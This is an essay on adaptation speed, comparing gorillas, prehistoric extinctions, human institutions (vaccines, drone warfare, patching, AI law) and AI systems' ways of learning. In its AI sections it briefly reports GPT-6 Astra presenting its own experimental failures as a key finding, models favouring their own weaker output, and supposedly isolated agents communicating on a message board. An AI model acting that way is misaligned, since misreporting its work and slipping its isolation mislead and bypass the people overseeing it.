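Human power has changed enormously since then. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) dates the first modern humans to about 300,000 years ago and estimates that perhaps a few hundred thousand were alive 70,000 years ago, roughly the number of gorillas today. Archaeologists have long puzzled over the delay between the first anatomically modern humans and the first signs of modern behaviour. *From hominins to humans*, published by Inhabiting the Anthropocene, describes a 2011 paper on this delay by the philosopher Kim Sterelny.

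The writer David Chapman uses this delay to argue against the gorilla analogy. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their most useful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution and without any increase in innate intelligence. A reader quotes this passage under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

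The history of gorillas supports much of this. Modern humans and gorillas have both lived in Africa for about 300,000 years, and people were more intelligent the whole time. Yet the survival of gorillas as a whole probably came to depend on people only in the last century or two, as guns, logging and farms spread into their forests. The difference in intelligence can't by itself explain such a recent change.

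Bostrom could still be right that intelligence made the technology possible. If so, a more intelligent species can live beside a less intelligent one for thousands of generations before gaining control. The case also can't separate the other three explanations, because human knowledge, population and adaptation speed all grew over the same period.

### Animals that had never met people

Chapman probably underestimates the people of 50,000 years ago, since many large animals disappeared after people reached their regions. Scientific American's *The Garden of Our Neglect* blames humans for the loss of mastodons, mammoths, American cheetahs and giant kangaroos by 10,000 years ago. It says the smaller species that survived were better at breeding quickly or escaping detection.

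Toward the end of the last ice age, Africa lost about a fifth of its genera of large mammals, Eurasia about a third, North America about 70%, and South America and Australia more than 80%. The losses were smallest in Africa, where human ancestors had been hunting for the longest, and largest in Australia and the Americas, where people arrived late and already had effective weapons.

The palaeontologist Paul Martin argued that American animals died out because they had no experience of human hunters. African animals had lived with human ancestors for over two million years, while those ancestors slowly became better hunters. This resembles the plate experiment, where bacteria adapted to a dose that rose in steps but failed when they met the highest dose at once. If Martin was right, the extinctions fit the speed explanation quite well, because the animals with the least time to adapt suffered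 most. The hunters did not need to innovate quickly, because weapons that people had developed over many thousands of years reached North American mammoths all at once.

But some moose became wary of wolves again within one generation, which suggests inexperience might not have lasted long. Learned fear may also have given little protection. An elephant-sized animal cannot easily hide, and its usual defence of standing its ground would have made it an easy target for spears.

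Slow breeding could explain the extinctions without inexperienced prey or clever hunters. Suppose a population of a million large animals can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters kill 4%. The population shrinks by about 1% a year and falls below a thousand in roughly 700 years. Hunters could cause this decline using the same spears throughout, without anyone noticing it. Slow breeding also explains why large species disappeared more often than small ones. It explains the difference between continents less well, because African elephants and rhinoceroses also breed slowly but survived.

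Klotz links intelligence to slow breeding, citing a study which found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Intelligence may help an individual animal survive while leaving its species more vulnerable to hunting.

Other researchers attribute many of the extinctions to climate. North America lost many of its large mammals between about 13,000 and 11,000 years ago, when temperatures were changing sharply, so the timing fits both explanations. However, most of those animals had survived the ends of earlier ice ages. Islands provide a better test, because people reached many of them at other times. Ground sloths died out on the American mainland about 11,000 years ago but survived in the Caribbean for roughly another 6,000 years, until around the time people arrived. New Zealand's moa, giant flightless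 birds, disappeared within about two centuries of human settlement in the thirteenth century. Climate probably made some of the continental extinctions worse, but it can't easily explain why the island extinctions followed human arrival. It is harder to say how much the animals' inexperience contributed, as opposed to their slow breeding.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

The LessWrong post under which Chapman's argument appears mainly compares chimpanzees with leopards. If greater intelligence gives one species control over another, chimpanzees should control the leopards they live alongside, since chimpanzees are presumably smarter. But they have nothing like the power over leopards that people have over chimpanzees, and leopards often kill them. In 1991, the primatologist Christophe Boesch estimated that leopards were the leading cause of death among chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory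 Coast. Chimpanzees do better in groups, which can sometimes drive a leopard away, so coordination seems to help them more than their advantage in intelligence does.

The post's author, who claims no expertise, concludes that there may be a qualitative divide between humans and other animals, and that intelligence may give control only to a species that has crossed it. One reader similarly objects that all the other pairs of animals fall below the level at which intelligence starts to matter most. This weakens the leopard example as evidence against Bostrom, who thinks humans' small lead in intelligence was decisive because it made language and technology possible. But it also weakens the usual gorilla analogy, because a lead in intelligence would bring control only if it also crossed some threshold, and nobody knows whether there is another threshold above the human level.

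The readers suggest several candidates for the human threshold, including weapons as good as the bow, stored food and shelter, and the ability to pass on knowledge reliably. One thinks a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI could only accumulate it faster than people do, and could not differ from people as people differ from chimpanzees. Others reply that machines might have further advantages, such as the ability to copy themselves.

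The leopard case is weak evidence about adaptation speed. Both animals breed slowly and both can learn, so the speed explanation correctly predicts that neither dominates, but the explanation based on cumulative culture predicts the same.

### What happened to the gorillas

People have reduced gorilla numbers by hunting them and taking their forests, and disease has killed many more. Hunters shoot gorillas for meat or catch them in snares meant for other animals. Logging and mining companies build roads that make remote forest easier to reach, and farmers clear land for crops. By one estimate, Ebola, a virus that also kills people, killed about 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of Congo in 2002 and 2003. Western lowland gorillas are by far the most numerous kind. Surveys suggested that there were about 360,000 of them in 2013 and their number was falling by about 2.7% a year. If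 that continued for one gorilla generation of 19 years, the population would shrink by about 40%.

Mountain gorillas have done much better. The population in the Virunga Mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, fell to about 250 in 1981 but had grown to about 600 by 2016. With a second population in Uganda, mountain gorillas now number more than a thousand. Thirty-five years is less than two gorilla generations, so genetic adaptation can hardly explain the recovery.

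The primatologist Martha Robbins and colleagues studied the reasons in 2011, using records of the Virunga gorillas from 1967 to 2008. Researchers and tourist guides had visited some groups regularly until the gorillas stopped running away. Field staff guarded these groups every day, vets treated their injuries and illnesses, and the groups grew by about 4.1% a year. Groups that still avoided people had only the ordinary protection of a guarded park, and they shrank by about 0.7% a year. The researchers estimated that veterinary treatment could explain up to 40% of the difference, and thought better protection from poachers probably explained the rest. People did not choose at random which groups to visit, but the difference is large, and the groups that grew were the ones that had become less wary of humans.

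Would gorillas be better off if they adapted faster? It depends on the threat:

- Against Ebola, faster adaptation might help a great deal. Australian rabbits evolved considerable resistance to myxomatosis, a deadly virus, within a couple of decades of its release in 1950. A gorilla population that bred as quickly might do the same, provided that useful gene variants existed.
- Against hunting, faster learning could help gorillas avoid snares and people, and faster breeding could replace more of the animals that hunters kill. Many rodents survive heavy hunting this way. But hunters with guns could still kill as many gorillas as they were willing to track down.
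- Against the loss of forest, there is even less that gorillas could do. They might learn to eat crops, as some already do, but farmers then have a reason to kill them.

So a plausible increase in adaptation speed could have left more gorillas alive, but it would not have given them control over their future. For that, they would have needed to do things they couldn't, such as make weapons or take part in human politics. Speeding up the ways they already adapted would not have given them these abilities, just as faster mutation did not get bacteria across the plate any sooner.

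Speed may still have helped create the problem. People developed guns, roads and large states far faster than gorillas could evolve even modest defences, and gorillas would probably be much safer if human technology had stayed as it was 50,000 years ago. But human speed mattered because cumulative culture kept making new kinds of action possible.

The speed explanation also doesn't account for what the stronger side wants. Armed hunters and armed rangers have the same technology and the same advantage over gorillas in adaptation speed, but gorillas decline near hunters and recover near rangers. Habituated gorillas in the Virungas have done well by not running from people, because the people who come each day are guards and vets. If the patrols stopped, their tameness would make them the easiest gorillas to shoot.

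## How fast human institutions respond under pressure

The patrols that protect mountain gorillas depend on a park authority, laws against poaching, and charities that pay for trackers and vets. Institutions like these usually respond to a new problem more slowly than a single hunter or inventor would. Their response has six steps:

- Notice: somebody realises that something has changed.
- Agree: enough people accept the same account of the problem.
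- Decide: somebody with the authority to act chooses a response.
- Produce: people design the response, make it and test it.
- Deploy: the response reaches the people or machines that need it.
- Correct: people find its faults, or see that the problem has changed, and revise it.

The steps can overlap, and the slowest one differs from case to case.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. Less than two weeks later, scientists around the world had the genetic sequence of the virus, according to the pharmaceutical industry federation IFPMA. The table shows the progress of the American company Moderna's vaccine from that point until US regulators authorised it.

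| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 10 January to 13 January | 3 |
| Make, check and ship the first batch | 13 January to 24 February | 42 |
| Prepare the first human trial | 24 February to 16 March | 21 |
| Run trials, up to the final count of cases | 16 March to 25 November | 254 |
| Review and authorise | 25 November to 18 December | 23 |

The design took three days because most of the work was already done. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had studied the original SARS virus in the 2000s and modified an existing vaccine design to match the new virus. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team altered the virus's spike protein on a computer within a day of seeing the genetic sequence. Within five days they had started manufacturing the vaccine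 for human trials, without waiting for animal test results.

Trials took about three-quarters of the 343 days. In the largest one, researchers gave some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then waited for people to catch COVID-19. NIH reports that by 25 November, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill, compared with 11 in the vaccine group, a reduction of about 94%. Better scientists could not have made this step much faster, because its length depended on how quickly the virus spread among the volunteers.

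Deployment then took longer than all the earlier steps combined. By the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, about half of the world's people had received a full initial course of a COVID-19 vaccine. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a single dose.

The virus evolved in the meantime, and the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants became dominant one after another in many countries between early 2021 and early 2022. Scientists identified Omicron in November 2021, and Moderna presented a vaccine adapted to it seven months later, on 28 June 2022, to US government advisers. By then, newer forms of Omicron were replacing the one it targeted, so regulators asked for another change, and updated boosters became available in the United States only in September. As in the moving-optimum model, the response lagged behind its target. People could tolerate this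 lag because the original vaccine still protected well against severe illness.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use small drones to find and attack targets. Most of these drones originally took their commands by radio, so each side jammed the frequencies the other used. Drone makers responded by using more frequencies, and later by adding links that switch between them automatically. Some drones now take their commands through a fibre-optic cable that they trail behind them, so jamming doesn't work on them.

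*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, describes innovation cycles that last weeks rather than months or years. In the summer of 2025, Samuel Bendett of the research institute CNA concluded that the two sides were developing new drones and defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months, according to an article published by the think tank CEPA.

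The CEPA article also describes one full cycle. In October 2025, Russian troops began advancing in vehicles under cover of thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. In early November they broke through near the city of Pokrovsk. Ukrainian units then fitted many of their drones with thermal cameras, which can see through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. The article credits the cameras, though Russia's heavy losses may also have slowed the advance. On that account, the response took about two months and relied on thermal cameras that already existed.

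The cycle is short partly because soldiers deal directly with drone builders, so few others have to agree to a change. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a report for the French institute Ifri, found that front-line units often devised defences against drones faster than official purchasing could respond.

Bigger changes take longer. Kostiuk and colleagues divide the development of aerial drones into eight phases over four years, an average of six months each. They think fibre-optic drones made the jamming race obsolete in 2024. Molloy's interviews suggest that this is too strong, since both sides still fly and jam radio-controlled drones. But no improvement in jamming could have stopped a drone controlled through a cable, so defenders had to find a different kind of defence, such as nets and shotguns.

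Adapting quickly has not given Russia or Ukraine control over the other, because both do it. One of Ukraine's most successful operations was also one of its slowest. On 1 June 2025, its security service attacked five air bases deep inside Russia with drones hidden in trucks. Molloy reports that the plan had taken just over 18 months. It worked because Russian forces didn't know about it and so had nothing to adapt to.

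### Fixing software flaws

When somebody finds a security flaw in a program, its maker usually releases a patch, new code that removes the flaw. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the patch. Most organisations begin after the design work is finished, so they spend nearly all of the remaining time deciding what to patch, testing the patches and installing them.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025 organisations took a median of 43 days to patch such a flaw completely, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon's annual data breach report, quoted in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier.

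Attackers have become much faster. Google's researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that, on average, the first known attack came a week before the patch. This average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they exploited long before anyone else noticed could pull it well below zero. Even so, an organisation that installed every patch on the day of its release would have been too late in many cases.

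The number of flaws to fix is part of the problem. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion repair records, counting each affected machine separately. The yearly total rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. The share still open after 28 days was 35% in the latest year, up from 27% the year before but down from roughly 45% at the start of the period. Organisations were therefore patching a larger share within 28 days than at the start, but the number left open grew sixfold. Verizon suggests the data may show a "speed of light" for any process that depends on human review and approval. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells automated patching, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

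On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous security flaws within three days. But agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the new deadlines, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline.

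CISA hopes to free up time for urgent fixes by delaying the rest. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days, and 60% could wait for the next routine upgrade.

Some of the delay is useful. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An organisation that tests updates before installing them takes longer to fix security flaws but is less likely to have its computers crash.

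### AI legislation

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known general law on AI, bans some uses and sets rules for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loans.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 |
| Parliament and member states reach a political deal | December 2023 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 |
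| First bans apply | February 2025 |
| Commission proposes delaying the high-risk rules | 19 November 2025 |
| Delay enters into force | 27 July 2026 |
| Original date for most high-risk rules | 2 August 2026 |
| New date for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| New date for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The EU took 32 months to agree on the AI Act after the Commission proposed it, and the problem changed during that time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal, and lawmakers then added rules for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission's draft had not covered.

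Putting the rules into effect will take even longer than agreeing on them. Stand-alone high-risk systems will come under the rules 40 months after the Act entered into force, and more than six and a half years after it was proposed. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules were delayed partly so that companies would have the technical standards and guidelines they needed before the rules applied. But the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the amendment also aimed to reduce the regulatory burden, so the later dates partly reflect a political choice.

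The EU can legislate faster than this. The amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, just in time for the August deadline. It also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the ban applies from 2 December 2026, only four months after the amendment took effect. Companies can obey a simple ban without waiting for detailed technical standards.

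The US Congress has not yet passed a law regulating the most advanced AI models. In July, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which proposed audits and transparency reports for developers. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while President Trump opposed regulation.

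*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Only the SAFE draft has a Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

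The executive branch can act sooner. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models, which, according to Hashim and colleagues, would in effect put the Trump administration's existing approach into law. A White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Executive measures need fewer people to agree, but a later president can reverse them more easily than a law.

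Even the slowest of these responses is fast compared with gorilla evolution. The AI Act's last new deadline falls a little over seven years after the Act was proposed, which is less than half a gorilla generation. That delay is much more serious when the problem changes every few months.

### Where the time goes

In the vaccine, patching and EU cases, people had a design or a draft long before most of the intended users had the finished response. This limits how much an institution gains from having better ideas sooner. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for the same problem:

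overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that one step takes, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. Designing Moderna's vaccine took 3 of the 343 days, so p is about 0.009. Even designing it instantly would have made the whole process less than 1% faster. Trials took 254 days, so p is about 0.74. Doubling their speed would have made the whole process about 1.6 times as fast and brought authorisation forward by about four months.

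The formula counts only the time after the sequence was published. Better design can still help in other ways, for example by producing a vaccine that is easier to store or works against more variants.

An emergency can shorten the slow steps severalfold. Before COVID-19, the fastest vaccine to go from laboratory to licence was the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, which took about four years. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took less than one, largely because governments and companies paid for steps to overlap. For instance, manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and would have thrown them away if it had failed. Legislatures can also act quickly. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later.

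The CEPA article puts the US development cycle for drones at three or four years and says that tactics and technology in Ukraine change 12 times faster. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of war, because it compares whole American development programmes with changes that are often small modifications to existing drones.

An emergency can speed up institutions only after people recognise it. Rising deaths made the danger of COVID-19 hard to ignore, and soldiers in Ukraine notice at once when their drones stop working. A threat that grows gradually, or that experts disagree about, may leave an institution stuck at the second step. Emergency measures also take money and attention from other work, so an institution can't treat every problem as an emergency.

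Preparation lets people complete some of the steps before the threat appears. Vaccine researchers had done this with the original SARS virus. Kutscher recommends that organisations keep their backups separate from their main networks, so that an attacker who gets in can't destroy both. This limits the damage even if the patch comes too late. Lawmakers can prepare too. The SAFE draft would let the US Commerce Secretary order an emergency halt almost as soon as it became law, so officials would not have to wait for Congress to agree on each new danger. Preparation helps only if people have guessed roughly what kind of threat to expect.

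### How far these cases generalise

These four cases can't show how fast institutions respond on average. The COVID-19 vaccine is famous because it was developed quickly. Scientists identified HIV in 1983 and still had no licensed vaccine four decades later, despite a great deal of money and effort. The spike protein of the COVID-19 virus was a much easier target, so the case shows how fast institutions can move when a solution is within reach.

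The evidence from Ukraine has a similar bias, since successful countermeasures attract more attention than failed ones. Molloy warns that the findings on drones are neither universal nor definitive. The patching figures cover flaws that attackers are known to use, a small and unusually dangerous minority. They also describe 2025, before the latest AI models, as Verizon (2026) points out. The AI Act is an unusually broad law that 27 countries had to negotiate, so a narrower law in one country might take much less time.

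The finding that deployment takes longer than design is probably more general, at least where many separate people or organisations have to act. It held for vaccines, software and law, which have little else in common. The drone units are a partial exception because the people who needed the response could often build or modify it themselves.

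## How fast AI systems adapt

An AI company that runs its model on its own servers avoids much of the usual delay in deployment, because it can move all its users to a better version at about the same time. How soon it has a better version depends on the channel of adaptation. AI systems have several such channels, with cycle times from seconds to months.

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, and agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. A model's lasting knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that developers set by training it on examples. While it works, the model also uses its context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. A new sentence in the context can change its behavior within seconds, while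 changing the weights takes longer but has a lasting effect.

### Adjusting within a task

An AI agent reads the result of each step before it chooses the next. If it runs a program and the program crashes, the error message enters the context and the agent can try a different fix. Its weights don't change during the task, so anything it has worked out but not saved is lost when the task ends. The context also has a maximum length, so on long tasks the system has to summarise the older parts, and details can get lost.

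Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills applies most directly to this channel. A person who plays decent chess after fifty games scores higher on this measure than a program that needs fifty million games, even if the program eventually plays better.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designs tests of this ability. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the latest one in March 2026, a set of simple games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge. The foundation tried them on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

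ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline. At first the baseline was the second-best human result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much weight, because one unlucky early choice could put the lowest possible number of actions out of reach. The baseline is now the median result among people who completed the level.

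| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tested by May 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tested by May 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | Released September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | Released September 2026 | 99.9% |

The first two scores are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the others from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When GPT-6 Astra kept its earlier reasoning and ran at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

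So at least one AI system now needs less experience than a typical person to learn an unfamiliar game. But the test counts actions, and players can think for as long as they like between them, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra learned in less time. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world and that a near-perfect score doesn't prove human-level general intelligence.

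The research institute Epoch AI has tested models on office work that its own staff do, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models were worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work like coding. For instance, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart that no Epoch designer would have made. In another task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

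A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness matters a great deal for adaptation, because a system that can't recognise the better of two results will often keep the worse one.

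### Notes and memory

An agent can keep what it has learned by saving notes in a file. On a later task, the system puts the file, or the relevant part of it, back into the context. Some chatbots store facts about a user in the same way. Writing a note takes seconds, and the note lasts until somebody deletes it.

The two GPT-6 Astra results show how much performance can depend on what a model keeps. Both setups used the same weights and games. In one, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and its best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. The second setup was also about 3.7 times as fast overall. The model's notes were precise, with a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves, but they evidently left out information it needed.

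In a third setup, the model could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for the rules of combat and another to predict where patrols would go. It wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. In Dennett's terms, it behaved like a Gregorian creature that makes its own mental tools.

A model can learn less from notes than from training. A note can record which office printer is broken, but a skill that takes long practice may not fit into a page of advice. The system also has to find the right note when it needs it. A wrong note can do lasting damage, because the model may rely on it in every later task.

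### Copying and sharing between instances

Once one instance (a running copy) of a model has written a useful note or program, thousands of others can have it within seconds. Amundsen's crew needed two winters to learn from the Netsilik, partly because nobody could copy a skill directly from one person to another. The limits on sharing among instances are mostly deliberate. Companies keep different customers' instances apart for privacy and security, so a trick that a model discovers for one customer normally doesn't reach the others.

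Copies of the same model can try different ideas on the same task. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran the same research agent several times on each task and found that the runs stopped improving at quite different scores. Each run kept exploring variations on a few related ideas, and more computing time often didn't help. To remedy this, Papailiopoulos stopped the agent at regular intervals and started several copies from its files, each with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the next round started from the files of the copy with the best score.

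On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this method scored 66% higher than a single run with the same amount of computing power, and 44% higher than the best of several independent runs. The second comparison is more relevant to culture because both methods use many copies, but only this one lets later copies build on earlier copies' work. Some of the gain may come from the empty conversations, which leave the copies less influenced by the previous run's reasoning.

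This resembles the way people improve a tool by copying whoever is most successful. It worked on tasks where a score showed which copy was ahead. On other tasks, the agents would have to judge each other's work, which Hong's results suggest they do badly. Papailiopoulos's runs also lasted days at most and covered one task at a time, so they don't show the open-ended accumulation that Morgan and Feldman see in human culture. Sharing can also start without anyone planning it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board.

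### Hinton's argument about shared weights

Copying files lets instances share what they can put into words or code. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital models can share far more. Ten thousand students who each take a different course can't all end up knowing the content of every course, but identical copies of a neural network can do something close to that.

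It works because each copy has exactly the same weights. Every copy studies different examples and calculates how each weight should change to improve its answers. The system averages these proposed changes and applies the average to all the copies:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here n is the number of copies, η is a small number that sets the step size, and gᵢ is the gradient that copy i calculates. The gradient gives the direction of change in each weight that would increase that copy's errors. After the step, all the copies are identical again, and each has learned from examples that only the others saw.

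Brains can't pool learning like this. Each person's neurons are connected differently, so the connection strengths from one brain would be useless in another. A teacher can only produce sentences, and the student has to adjust until they can produce similar ones. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly a hundred bits. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each exchanges up to 16 trillion bits in a single update. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds without a break would need about 25,000 years to say that much.

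The comparison exaggerates how much more useful knowledge the copies share. Most of those trillions of bits make tiny adjustments, and many of the copies produce nearly the same ones. A short sentence such as "those berries are poisonous" can teach a lot to a listener who already knows what berries and poison are. Models have also typically needed far more text to learn a language than a child hears. Hinton's argument is about how quickly copies can pool what they learn, and they could do that quickly even if each copy learned little from each example.

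Developers already use this method to train large models, with thousands of chips working on different examples at once. But the leading models do not pool their experience in this way once they are in use. If ten thousand instances of Claude each fix a different bug, the fixes will not change the model's weights unless the developer later trains it on records of that work. Until then, a new instance will have no information about the fixes unless someone gives it notes on them.

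### Further training and continual learning

In further training, a developer changes an existing model's weights, using methods such as training on good examples or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer then tests and deploys the new version. The changes last, and every copy of the new version has them without having to look anything up.

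The cycle can be short for a narrow product. The code editor company Cursor said in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted the suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one took one and a half to two hours. Cursor could do this because it made hundreds of millions of suggestions a day and got quick, simple feedback on them. A hospital that wanted a model to learn from treatment outcomes might wait months for each result.

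Training a model on new material can also weaken abilities it already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that improves a model's Norwegian legal writing may make its arithmetic worse. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in old examples, or by leaving most weights unchanged and training a small additional set. Either way, they have to retest the whole model, because they can't easily predict which abilities will suffer.

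Continual learning, in which a system keeps updating its weights from its work without forgetting what it knew, has not been fully achieved as of late 2026. The leading general models still come as numbered versions whose weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so anything they learn on the job has to be stored in the context or a file. A new employee usually gets better through practice over the first hundred days, whereas a model starts its hundredth day with the same weights as its first, plus any notes it has kept.

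### New model generations

Leading developers now release new versions every few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, according to Jozefiak's *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (2026). Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) dates Fable 5.1 to 1 September and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 3 September. Fable 5.2 was available by 16 November, when Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

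These intervals are shorter than the full cycle of developing a model, because AI companies work on several models at once. Similarly, a car factory may finish a car every minute, though each car takes much longer to build. If a new problem appears today, the model that comes out next month may be too far along for its developers to address it.

A new version of a model can also speed up the faster ways of adapting. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on a simulated test of computer use, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and scores higher.

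Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of progress between versions. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then tested AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

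According to METR (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

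The trend is more certain than the horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. For its January update, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

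Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tenfold increase in a year is about 2.3 million darwins, a hundred times Perreault's figure for artefacts over the same interval. That rate deserves little weight, partly because equal increases can differ so much in difficulty and partly because a longer time horizon is a different kind of improvement from a longer arrowhead.

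Progress also looks slower outside the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. METR's own update found weaknesses in judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have focused their training.

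### Improvement and adaptation

A football club can get better every season by buying better players, even if none of its players learns anything. Time horizons measure a similar kind of improvement, since each point on METR's chart is a different model. Later models are better because developers had new ideas, collected more data and used more computing power. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an online analysis, linked the faster trend to growing spending on reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that spending could no longer grow as fast. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

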